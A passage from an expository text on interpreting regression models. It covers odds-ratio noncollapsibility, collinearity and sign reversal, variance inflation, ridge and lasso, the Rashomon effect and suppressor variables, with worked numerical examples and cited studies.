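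The logistic version replaces 1 with 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. It is only approximate, because the sum of a logistic error and a normal variable is not logistic. Carina Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression: Why We Cannot Do What We Think We Can Do*, checked the approximation on 1,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 cases each. The true coefficient of x1 was 1, and the omitted feature had a variance of 1.

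| Coefficient of the omitted feature | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for x1 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Value from the formula | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The change is larger in odds ratios than in coefficients. Norton and Dowd simulated a hidden score from five independent features, with coefficients of 0.5, 1, 2, 1 and 3, and fitted models with and without the last two. Adding them raised the logit coefficient of the third feature from 1.00 to 3.66, and its odds ratio from 2.7 to 39. In the probit models, if the omitted features each have a variance of 1, the formula predicts that leaving them out multiplies the other coefficients by 1/√11, or 0.30. The actual factors ranged from 0.29 to 0.32.

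### An odds ratio that shrinks when groups are pooled

The same thing happens without any hidden score. Suppose doctors treat a random half of the patients in each of two equally large groups and record who recovers.

| | Probability without treatment | Probability with treatment | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.4 |
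| Both groups | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

Treatment raises the odds of recovery from 1/9 to 1 in group A and from 1 to 9 in group B, a factor of 9 in each. In the pooled data the odds rise from 3/7 to 7/3, a factor of only 49/9, or about 5.4. Treatment is independent of group, so confounding does not explain the smaller factor. The risk difference (the gap between the treated and untreated probabilities) is 0.4 in both groups and in the pooled data. A logistic regression on treatment and group reproduces all four group-level probabilities, with a treatment coefficient of ln 9 = 2.20. If we drop group, the coefficient falls to 1.69.

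The pooled odds ratio is smaller because pooling averages probabilities, while the effect within each group is a constant shift in log-odds. A patient halfway between the two groups in log-odds would go from a probability of 0.25 to 0.75, again an odds ratio of 9. But the average probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, which are closer to 0.5.

Statisticians call the 9 a conditional odds ratio and the 5.4 a marginal one. They call the odds ratio noncollapsible because, even without confounding, its value for a whole population need not be a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Here both subgroup values are 9, so no weighted average of them equals 5.4. The ratio of probabilities does not have this problem, since it is 5 in group A and 1.8 in group B, and the pooled value of 2.3 lies between them. Agresti and colleagues note that the odds ratio does collapse if treatment and group are independent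 among patients with the same outcome, which differs from being independent overall.

### Comparing models, groups and studies

Social scientists often add features to a model step by step to see how much of an earlier feature's effect the new ones account for. In linear regression, a coefficient that shrinks as features are added points to confounding or to an intermediate cause. Williams and Jorgensen (2023), in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*, show how this practice misleads with logistic regression. They constructed 500 cases with two uncorrelated yes-or-no features. The first feature's logit coefficient was 2.17 on its own and 4.50 with the second included, while its linear regression coefficient was 0.48 both times.

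The problem can be harder to see in real data. In a survey of 1,372 voters in the 2008 American presidential election, the logit coefficient of being white on voting for Barack Obama was −2.32. Adding age, income and feelings towards George W. Bush and feminists reduced its size by only 8 per cent, to −2.13. In a linear model, the same additions reduced the gap in the probability of voting for Obama by 39 per cent, from 0.44 to 0.27. In the logistic model, the confounding that shrank the coefficient and the rescaling that enlarged it largely cancelled. Mood points out that rescaling can only enlarge a coefficient when a feature is added, so a decline must come from correlation between features. A coefficient that stays the same could mean either that there was no confounding or that rescaling offset it.

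Unmeasured influences can also distort comparisons between groups. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, fitted separate models of promotion for 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8 per cent for men and 4 per cent for women, a significant difference. Universities may have rewarded women less for the same work, but Allison suggested that unmeasured influences on promotion might instead have varied more among women, which would shrink all their coefficients. He fitted a model in which the effects were the same for both sexes and only the spread of these influences differed. The estimated spread was 26 per cent lower for men, and letting all the effects differ as well did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13).

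Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Mood also points out that if the true effects of several features are smaller in one group, the test can lead a researcher to wrongly attribute this to a difference in spread. Every slope in Allison's data was smaller for women. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Williams, 2009) therefore advises against using the method routinely and proposes a broader family of models, with one equation for the outcome and another for its spread. These models also rest on assumptions, because yes-or-no data cannot separate effects on the outcome from effects on its spread.

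The problem also affects meta-analyses. Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, imagine three trials of a treatment for lung disease, one with smokers, one with non-smokers and one with equal numbers of both. The log odds ratio is −0.5 in each of the first two trials but −0.425 in the mixed trial, so averaging the three gives −0.475. Allowing the effect to vary randomly between trials does not help, because mixing always pulls the result towards zero. Campbell and Jansen expect the bias to be small compared with ordinary sampling error unless the baseline risks differ greatly. In their simulated data, the standard method gave −0.458, with an interval from −0.58 to −0.34.

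*Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) explains which patient features matter when a trial's result is applied to other patients. With a directly collapsible measure such as the risk difference, only features that change the size of the treatment's effect matter, but with an odds ratio, features that only raise or lower the baseline risk matter too. The marginal odds ratio can also change within a single study. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) simulates analyses that treat medical records as a series of trials starting at successive times. The treatment's conditional coefficient was always 1, yet the marginal odds ratio rose from one starting time to the next because the patients still eligible became more alike. The paper also reports that 30 of 38 published analyses of this kind used noncollapsible measures.

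### Remedies and their costs

Norton and Dowd recommend average marginal effects in most cases. Leaving out a feature shrinks the coefficient b, but it also moves the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, where p(1 − p) is larger, so the product of the two, which is the marginal effect, changes little on average. In their simulation, the average marginal effect of the third feature was 0.197 before they added the last two features and 0.203 after. This stability depends on averaging over cases. In one of Mood's examples, adding an unrelated feature left the average marginal effect at 0.14 but raised the effect for a case with average features from 0.157 to 0.251.

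An average marginal effect can hide large differences within a population. Norton and Dowd modelled whether 16,278 American adults took prescription drugs. Each additional year of age raised the probability by 0.78 percentage points on average, but the effect varied up to threefold with age, sex and insurance. Calculating marginal effects also requires the true baseline probability, which a case-control study does not provide, so Norton and Dowd prefer odds ratios for those studies.

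Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, object that average marginal effects can themselves be highly sensitive to rescaling. The simulations by Mood and by Norton and Dowd used unrelated features, so they do not answer this for the correlated features that Karlson and colleagues were concerned with. Their own method separates confounding from rescaling in two steps:

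1. Regress the added feature on the feature of interest and keep the residual, as in the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.
2. Fit the model with this residual in place of the added feature, and compare the coefficient of interest with the one in the ordinary full model.

A model that includes homework and one that replaces it with its residual from a regression on tuition make the same predictions, so their coefficients have the same scale. Suppose that tuition and homework in the probit exam model each have a standard deviation of 1 hour and a correlation of 0.5. Each extra hour of tuition then goes with an average of half an hour more homework, and the homework residual has a variance of 0.75. Without homework, the coefficient of tuition is (0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5)/√(1 + 0.36 × 0.75) = 0.976. Comparing this with 0.8, the coefficient when homework is included, suggests that homework accounts for 18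 per cent of the effect of tuition. With the homework residual in the model, the coefficient of tuition is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the true share is 0.3/1.1, or 27 per cent.

The percentage has no unit, but the difference of 0.3 is still measured relative to the unexplained spread of the full model, and the calculation assumes that the full model is correct. The method also does not cover differences between samples or groups, a restriction stated in the title of the published version, *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Same-sample Nested Models Using Logit and Probit*.

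Risk differences avoid the problem, and a linear model estimates them directly, though it can predict probabilities outside 0 and 1. They are also less transferable than odds ratios between populations with different baseline risks. A treatment that raises the probability of recovery by 0.4 in groups A and B cannot do so in a group where 70 per cent recover untreated, whereas an odds ratio of 9 is possible at any baseline. Campbell and Jansen give this as the main argument for keeping the odds ratio.

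*Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) keeps the odds ratio but changes the model, so that the treatment's log odds ratio after adjusting for other features equals the marginal one by design. It therefore estimates the counterpart of the 5.4 rather than the 9, but this requires assuming that the dependence between the features and the outcome follows a Gaussian copula, which joins variables of any distribution through an underlying joint normal distribution.

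The scale σ cancels in the ratio of two coefficients from the same model, so omitting any independent normal feature from the probit model doesn't change the conclusion that an hour of tuition has the same effect as an hour and twenty minutes of homework. It doesn't change the sign of a coefficient either.

### Whether the coefficients are at fault

Mood's article led to a widespread change in how researchers report their results, which she describes in a follow-up, *Logistic regression: Uncovering unobserved heterogeneity* (2017). Others thought the alarm was excessive. Maarten Buis responded in 2015 with a talk subtitled *Why we often can do what we think we can do*, and Kuha and Mills (2017) argue in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models* that most researchers have nothing to worry about.

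Kuha and Mills accept the mathematics but ask what a researcher wants to estimate. If the subject is death or voting itself, the hidden variable is only a device for deriving the model, and its spread is irrelevant. They examined 100 articles that cited Mood, 84 of which analysed a yes-or-no outcome. None distinguished the outcome from a hidden variable, and a hidden variable of possible interest existed in only 17 per cent. They quote Berkson, who complained in 1951 that his "probitistic friends" were measuring the variability of something that might not exist. Where the hidden variable is real, as with academic ability, they recommend measuring it with several indicators instead of inferring it from one yes-or-no answer. In their view, Allison's correction only moves the assumptions from one part of the model to another.

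Kuha and Mills also argue that an effect can be genuine without being the same everywhere. If two perfect randomised experiments give odds ratios of 6 for one group and 4 for another, the treatment raises the odds of success by a larger factor in the first group. This comparison is valid even though the groups differ in other causes of success, because an average effect is always an average over a particular group.

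On this view, the conditional odds ratio of 9 and the marginal odds ratio of 5.4 are both legitimate. A patient who knows which group she is in should use 9, and a health service that wants to know how treating everyone would change the odds of recovery in the whole population should use 5.4. Mood herself says that neither kind of curve is inherently wrong. It is a mistake to treat the conditional odds ratio as the marginal one, or to attribute the difference between them to confounding.

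The reply works well for comparing outcomes between groups. It does not justify adding features one at a time and reading each change in a coefficient as an explanation, because confounding did not cause the rise from 5.4 to 9. A conditional odds ratio also depends on which features the analyst conditions on. If a third feature split groups A and B further, the 9 could itself come from averaging over patients with a larger odds ratio, which is why Norton and Dowd say there is no single odds ratio to estimate.

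Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, study models of how social networks change, which use a version of logistic regression with many options. They prefer marginal effects for comparing models of the same network, but argue against removing every difference in scale, because an effect may really be larger in one setting than in another. In data on friendships in Glasgow, returning a friendship and having friends in common reinforced each other when pupils made new friends but partly replaced each other when pupils kept old ones, a contrast that the coefficients did not reveal.

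## Correlated features, unstable weights and reversed signs

Collinearity is strong linear dependence among the features of a model. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) uses body-fat data as an example, in which body weight has a correlation of 0.93 with hip size, 0.89 with chest size and 0.87 with abdomen size. A regression on all four estimates a separate coefficient for each, although few people have, for example, a large chest and a small abdomen. Such a model can predict well even when its coefficients have surprising signs and change from one sample to the next.

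### Two correlated features

Suppose a school predicts exam marks from two mock exams. All three variables are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average product of any two is their correlation. Let R1 and R2 be the mocks' correlations with the exam mark and r their correlation with each other. The normal equations of least squares then become

w1 + r w2 = R1

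r w1 + w2 = R2

Multiplying the second equation by r and subtracting it from the first leaves (1 − r²)w1 = R1 − rR2, so

w1 = (R1 − rR2)/(1 − r²)

and, by symmetry, w2 = (R2 − rR1)/(1 − r²).

With R1 = 0.60, R2 = 0.50 and r = 0.9, the weights are 0.79 and −0.21. The second mock has a negative weight although pupils who do well on it tend to do well in the exam. If it were related to the exam only through the first mock, its correlation with the exam would be rR1 = 0.54. The actual correlation is only 0.50, so among pupils with the same score on the first mock, those who did better on the second tend to do slightly worse in the exam. If R2 were 0.56 instead, just above 0.54, the weights would be 0.51 and 0.11.

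Shimono (2026), in *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube*, shows that the weight of feature 1 has the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome exactly when 0 < R1 < rR2 or rR2 < R1 < 0. Here R1 and R2 are the two features' correlations with the outcome, and r is the correlation between the features. So only the feature with the weaker correlation with the outcome can have its sign reversed. Standardised weights can also go beyond 1. In one of Shimono's examples, correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 with the outcome and 0.8 between the features give weights of 1.5 and −1.

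Large weights of opposite sign can be meaningful. Shimono also analyses 186 team seasons from Japan's Central baseball league. A team's final rank (1 is the champion) correlates at −0.42 with runs scored and 0.47 with runs allowed, which correlate at 0.42 with each other. The standardised weights are −0.75 and 0.79, so the model roughly uses the difference between runs scored and runs allowed. Its predictions correlate at 0.83 with the actual ranks, a much stronger correlation than either feature has alone.

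The sign of a weight also depends on which other features the analyst adds. In data space, adding a feature whose arrow lies between those of x and y reverses the sign of x's weight. Hu and Yang prove that for any data set there are extra columns that reverse any chosen set of signs and leave the others unchanged. They also simulated 20 observations with two nearly uncorrelated features whose true weights were both 0.2. About 2 per cent of columns of random noise turned the first weight negative and left the second positive. With true weights of 0.5, 0.24 per cent had this effect. A researcher with a large pool of candidate features can therefore often get the sign they want.

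This also happens without any intent to mislead. Hu and Yang cite research on economic growth that considered 67 possible explanations in nearly 89 million regressions. The weights of half of the 18 leading features changed sign in more than 2 per cent of the draws from the fitted distribution.

### The variance inflation factor

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a partial coefficient is the slope of the outcome on the part of the feature that the other features do not predict. Let q be the share of the feature's variance that the others do predict. For a single standardised feature and N observations, the sampling variance of the slope is s²/N, where s² is the unexplained variance of the outcome. If only a share 1 − q of the feature's variance is left to work with, the variance of its weight becomes

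(s²/N) × 1/(1 − q)

The factor 1/(1 − q) is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. The standard error grows by the square root of the VIF. With two features, q is r².

| Correlation between two features | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.3 |
| 0.98 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 0.99995 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the mock-exam model, s² is 0.63. With 100 pupils, each weight has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.08 if the mocks were uncorrelated. The second weight changed by 0.32, from −0.21 to 0.11. Estimates of that weight from two samples of 100 pupils from the same population would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

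*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the VIF without the usual textbook assumption that the true relation is linear. Without this assumption, the formula gives a lower bound on the variance. The features also differ from sample to sample, which can add variation that the formula leaves out.

### Directions that the data leave open

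One can split the mock-exam weights into a part that the two mocks share and a part that separates them:

shared part = (R1 + R2)/(2(1 + r)) = 1.10/3.8 = 0.29

separating part = (R1 − R2)/(2(1 − r)) = 0.10/0.2 = 0.50

The weights are 0.29 + 0.50 and 0.29 − 0.50, where 0.29 is the shared part and 0.50 is the separating part. The separating part is large because it divides a small difference between two correlations by another small number. When R2, the second feature's correlation with the outcome, rises to 0.56, the shared part rises only to 0.31, while the separating part falls to 0.20.

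This happens because a pupil's two mock scores are usually close. Raising the first weight by 0.3 and lowering the second by 0.3 changes a pupil's prediction by 0.3 times the gap between the scores, so the mean squared error rises by only 0.018. Raising both weights by 0.3 increases it by 0.342, 19 times as much. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights much more precisely than their difference.

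With more features, the eigenvectors of their correlation matrix take the place of the shared and separating parts. These are mutually perpendicular combinations of the features, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the variance of that combination across the data. If u₁, u₂, … are the eigenvectors, each of length 1, and R is the list of the features' correlations with the outcome, the least-squares weights are

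w = (1/λ₁)(u₁ · R)u₁ + (1/λ₂)(u₂ · R)u₂ + …

Moving the weights a distance d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the mean squared error by λd². Along directions where λ is tiny, even large changes in the weights barely raise the error. Sharma and colleagues call these directions soft modes, after the motions of a physical system that take little energy.

Soft modes tend to alternate in sign. For example, measuring the density around a particle over three increasing distances could give three features with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between the outer two.

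| Combination, scaled to length 1 | Variance λ | Factor 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + 1.03x2 + x3 | 2.74 | 0.4 |
| x1 − x3 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| x1 − 1.93x2 + x3 | 0.07 | 14.4 |

The last combination has the signs plus, minus, plus. It varies least, because it subtracts the middle feature from two others that closely resemble it, and least squares magnifies it most. Sharma and colleagues note that for longer chains of this kind, the eigenvectors are wave-like, and the waves get shorter as the eigenvalue falls.

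### Superconductors and simulated glass

They tested this account on two sets of physics data. The first contains 21,263 superconducting materials, with the temperature below which each loses its electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistics, such as the mean and the geometric mean, for each of eight properties of those elements. The second contains 40,000 particles from simulations of a glass-forming liquid. The task is to predict how far a particle moves from six local properties, each averaged over ten distances, which makes 60 features.

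Sharma and colleagues fitted each model 500 times to random resamples of the data. With ten observations per feature, the standard deviations of the weights across fits often matched or exceeded their averages. With 200 observations per feature, the weights varied much less, and the models explained 0.735 and 0.739 of the variance in unseen data, almost the same as in the data used for fitting. Yet the average weights hardly changed, and they still alternated in sign between neighbouring features. For instance, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights have opposite signs.

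Variation between samples and oscillation across similar features are therefore separate faults, although collinearity contributes to both. More data reduces the variation, since a weight's variance is proportional to 1/N, but not the oscillation, which comes from the correlations themselves. If the true correlations for the mock exams are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.9, the second weight is −0.21 however many pupils sit them. Oscillation is also not a sign of overfitting, since the large models predicted unseen data as accurately as the data they had seen.

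The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures only the first fault. Analysts often treat collinearity as severe when a feature's VIF exceeds 10, which means that the other features predict more than 90 per cent of its variance. The weighted mean of atomic radius in the superconductor data has a VIF of about 10,000, and the glass data contain even higher values. The atomic radius feature also has one of the largest weights in the superconductor model, so ranking features by weight size would put it near the top even though the other 80 features almost reproduce it.

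Sharma and colleagues require physically similar features to have weights of the same sign and similar size. Least squares does not guarantee this, and the baseball model shows that opposite weights on correlated features can carry most of the information. That model has two features, and their difference has an obvious meaning, but in a model with ten versions of one property, a reader would have to interpret differences of differences.

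### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression adds α times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error and minimizes the total. This replaces each factor 1/λ in the formula for the weights with 1/(λ + α). When λ is much larger than α, almost nothing changes, but soft modes shrink sharply. In the mock-exam model, 1 + r and 1 − r become 1 + r + α and 1 − r + α:

| α | Weight of mock 1 | Weight of mock 2 | Share of variance explained |
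|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.368 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.363 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.343 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.289 |

Ridge also limits the VIF. Under ridge, each eigenvector contributes λ/(λ + α)² to a feature's VIF, multiplied by the square of the feature's entry in that eigenvector. The fraction is largest when λ = α, where it equals 1/(4α), and the squared entries add up to 1. So

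VIF ≤ 1/(4α)

for any number of features and any correlations between them. An α of 0.025 is enough to bring every VIF down to 10 or less. In seven data sets, including ones on wine, household energy use and online news, Sharma and colleagues found that the largest VIF stayed close to this bound over a wide middle range of α.

A low VIF means that a weight would be similar in another sample, but the weight can still be far from the partial coefficient, because ridge reduces variance by adding bias. In the table, the correct partial coefficient for those correlations is −0.21, and the ridge weight of 0.10 is more stable but biased. As α grows, the weights approach the features' own correlations with the outcome, divided by α, so the signs that look more sensible under ridge are partly the signs of marginal associations.

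This makes it hard to say which α to trust. People usually choose the α that best predicts held-out data. In both physics data sets, predictions on unseen data improved only slightly as α rose from very small values to between 0.01 and 0.1, and got worse above that. The pattern of weights changed a great deal over the same range. In the glass model, the oscillation fell markedly only once α was above about 0.001. Prediction error barely depends on the weights along soft modes, so it is a poor guide to whether those weights make sense. Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one α for interpretation.

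As in the gene-activity simulation, the lasso tends to drop one of two correlated features. If we add 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights to the mean squared error in the mock-exam model, the weights become 0.55 and 0. If the mocks' correlations with the exam changed from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.60 the next year, the weights would become 0 and 0.55. A reader who saw only one year's model would conclude that one of the mocks was useless for predicting the exam.

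In the wage survey, age and education almost determine experience. When the scikit-learn tutorial refitted the model to different parts of the data with almost no penalty, the weights of age and experience always had opposite signs, but which one was positive varied. Ridge shared the weight between the two and made both positive. The lasso suppressed one of them, but the weights still varied a lot from one part of the data to another. Prediction quality was similar throughout.

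When there are many features, small changes to the data can drastically change which ones the lasso selects. Hu and Yang report a 2014 study in which removing 5 per cent of the observations changed the selected model by more than 15 terms on average. In the body-fat data, the lasso and two related methods rarely selected body weight, despite its high correlations with other measurements. Even so, Sharma and colleagues think selecting features is the way to keep linear models interpretable in physics, though they leave open which selection method works best.

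### Many models with nearly the same error

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) considers a linear regression that uses five of 30 candidate features, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Analysts usually pick the set with the lowest error, but many other sets generally come within 1 per cent of it. Breiman gives three illustrative equations of this sort. Only one feature appears in more than one of them, so they lead to different conclusions about which features matter. He called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but give very different accounts of a crime.

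Breiman also linked the effect to instability. When many models have about the same error, a slight change in the data can change which one fits best. Reducing a logistic regression from 15 features to 4 has this problem, and he suggested averaging over many competing models. In a study of toxic chemicals, an average of four-feature logistic regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one. But an average of logistic regressions is not a logistic regression, so it lacks the single set of odds ratios that made the model interpretable.

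The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) dates the formal definition to 2019 and reports that a feature's importance can vary widely across the set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that for least squares and ridge regression, the set is an ellipsoid around the best weights. The ellipsoid is longest in the directions where changing the weights raises the error least. There is no exact formula for the set in logistic regression, and *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) approximates it with an ellipsoid.

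The Rashomon ellipsoid extends further in the weights of features with a higher VIF. If we allow the mean squared error to rise by ε, a feature's weight can move by up to √(ε × VIF) in either direction, provided that the other weights adjust. In the mock-exam model, a tolerance of 2 per cent gives ε = 0.0126, so the second weight can lie anywhere from −0.47 to 0.05. In the superconductor model, atomic radius has a VIF of 10,000, so a tolerance of only 1 per cent lets its standardised weight move by about 5 in either direction.

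When features are correlated, their importance ranking can depend on which good model is used. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected many near-optimal sparse logistic models and found feature 599 in place of the expected feature 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they were nearly interchangeable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of collinear features can at once be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete. If one model relies more on feature j than on its correlated partner k, swapping their roles gives a model that relies more on k.

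One of the exceptions to this argument covers fitting methods that always return a single model, such as least squares. Two analysts who use least squares on the same data get the same ranking. That ranking can still change with the next sample, and an analyst who sees only one fit has only the standard errors as a warning.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates Breiman's conclusion that a large Rashomon set prevents modellers from determining which model generated the data. But the set can also help someone who only needs a readable predictor, because they can choose among its models. In the mock-exam model, dropping the second mock raises the error by 1.3 per cent and removes the puzzling negative weight. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes to a person's features that would bring a favourable decision from every model in an ellipsoid that approximates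 the set, so the advice does not depend on which near-equal model the decision-maker adopts.

### What stays well determined

Many statisticians think the alarm about collinearity is overdone. Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, describes it as unfortunate but not something to solve. He simulated 10,000 samples of 50 observations in which two features had a correlation of 0.98 and true weights of 0.4 and 1.9. The estimates of the first weight varied widely and often had the wrong sign, but their average was right. The confidence intervals were correspondingly wide and contained the true value as often as they should.

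In one such sample, neither weight differed significantly from zero, while a test of the whole model gave p = 0.001. Vanhove sees no contradiction, because the data show that at least one of the features matters but not which one. A wide interval for each weight correctly reflects that uncertainty. The remedies he accepts are more data, a design that separates the features, or extra features that reduce the unexplained variance. Dropping a feature or adding a penalty either biases the estimates or changes what is being estimated.

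This is a good answer to variation between samples, as long as the reader looks at the intervals and the form of the model is right, as it was in the simulation. For oscillation, Vanhove answers that the meaning of a weight never changes, and that readers forget the condition attached to it. Suppose older children get a negative weight in a model of foreign-language writing that also includes vocabulary and previous exposure to the language. The weight compares older children with younger ones who have the same vocabulary and exposure, so older children as a whole may still write better. By the same reasoning, the weight of mean atomic mass compares materials that differ in mean mass but have the same geometric mean mass and the same values for every other feature, which is a correct reading but a comparison few physicists would ask about.

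Joint effects are much easier to estimate than individual weights. In the mock-exam model with 100 pupils, each weight has a standard error of 0.18, but the average of the two has a standard error of 0.04. Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proves that when a group of features has almost no correlation with the rest of the model, the estimated average of their standardised weights becomes more precise as the correlations within the group rise towards 1. His example uses 13 batches of cement and four compounds that form two strongly correlated pairs. The amounts in each pair move in opposite directions, so he first reversed the sign of one compound in each pair.

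| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first weight | 31.6 | 14.3 |
| Pair 1, second weight | −2.3 | 15.8 |
| Pair 1, average | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| Pair 2, first weight | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Pair 2, second weight | 8.4 | 38.8 |
| Pair 2, average | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The individual weights are close to useless here, but each average is about ten times its standard error. In *A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity*, Tsao recommends such group effects because, unlike ridge regression, they require no change to least squares.

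Predictions are also well determined for cases that follow the usual pattern. One version of the mock-exam model has weights of 0.79 and −0.21, and the other has weights of 0.51 and 0.11. For a pupil one standard deviation above average on both mocks, they predict 0.58 and 0.61. For a pupil one standard deviation above average on the first mock and one below on the second, they predict 1.00 and 0.40. Such pupils are extremely rare while the correlation is 0.9, because a gap that large is 4.5 times the typical gap. If the school replaced the second mock with a very different test, such pupils would become common, and the choice between the two models would matter.

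Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, describe this as a general risk. Models with nearly the same accuracy in one hospital or period can perform very differently in another. They also point to research in which equal weights predicted better than estimated ones, because the data were too limited to measure the differences between the weights. Someone who only needs predictions may lose little by ignoring the separate weights of correlated features. But the physicists who built the glass data wanted to know which distance around a particle matters most for its motion, and they cannot learn that from an average over all ten distances.

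## Suppressor variables and causal readings of a weight

More data steadies the weights of correlated features, but a weight can mislead even when the data are unlimited and the model makes no errors. Suppose an electrode on the scalp picks up a brain signal s together with interference d from the heartbeat, while a second electrode picks up only the heartbeat:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best weights for recovering s are 1 and −1, because x1 − x2 = s + d − d = s. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second electrode records none of the signal. The second electrode's reading is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that gets a non-zero weight because it cancels noise in another feature. The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013).

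If s and d are independent with variance 1, x1 alone explains half the variation in the signal, x2 alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. A larger sample only brings the estimated weights closer to 1 and −1.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a hypothetical medical example of a suppressor, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects blood pressure for age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, age gets a negative weight, which a doctor could mistake for evidence that age protects against the disease.

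A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on x1 and the same average on x2. Because the noise in the two features is correlated, the formula for two normal classes gives x2 twice the weight of x1. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x1 and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

### Weights and patterns

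Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing backward models from forward models. A backward model computes the signal from the measurements, as all three base models do, and its weights describe how to extract the signal. A forward model describes how the signal gives rise to the measurements, and its parameters, called patterns, describe where the signal appears and how strongly. A surgeon deciding which brain tissue to remove needs the patterns, but the weights are enough for a device that turns a paralysed patient's brain activity into commands.

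For a model with one output, the conversion is

pattern = (covariance matrix of the features × weights) / variance of the output

In the electrode example, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. The output, x1 − x2, has variance 1, so

pattern of x1 = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/1 = 1

pattern of x2 = (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/1 = 0

The formula's numerator is each feature's covariance with the output. Dividing it by the output's variance gives the slope from regressing the feature on the output, the reverse of the original regression.

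In least squares, the errors are perpendicular to every feature, so a feature has the same covariance with the predictions as with the outcome. The patterns therefore contain the same information as the marginal associations. In the mock-exam model, with weights of 0.79 and −0.21, the patterns are 1.63 and 1.36, in the same proportion as the correlations of 0.60 and 0.50. A reader can tell from them that both mocks are related to the exam, but not whether the second adds anything to the first.

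The conversion assumes that the measurements are a linear mixture of signal and noise, and that the output is uncorrelated with the part of the measurements it does not account for. The resulting patterns describe the signal that the model extracted, which may not be the true one. If a penalty shrank the second electrode's weight to −0.5, the output would be s + 0.5d, which still contains some of the heartbeat, and the patterns would be 1.2 and 0.4. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its patterns. Patterns also cannot separate two brain processes that tend to occur together.

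Weights are proportional to patterns when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Brain recordings rarely meet these conditions. To see how much this matters, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 measurements on an 8 × 8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a stronger distractor appeared in the two upper corners. They fitted logistic regressions to predict the class and compared the results with the true pattern.

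| Quantity | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the class | 0.87 |
| Patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper-right corner, where the signal never appeared. These weights barely changed from one data set to the next, so they would have been significantly different from zero in a test. The lasso did not remove them, because a model that drops a suppressor predicts worse.

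Haufe and colleagues found a similar gap in scalp recordings from 59 electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes. Electrical activity at one point in the brain spreads smoothly across the scalp. Each of five patterns almost perfectly matched the spread from a single such point, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the corresponding weights had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

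In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues used a similar simulated grid to test methods that score how important each feature is. They proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 small images, fitted logistic regressions and checked whether each method gave its highest scores to the pixels that contained the signal.

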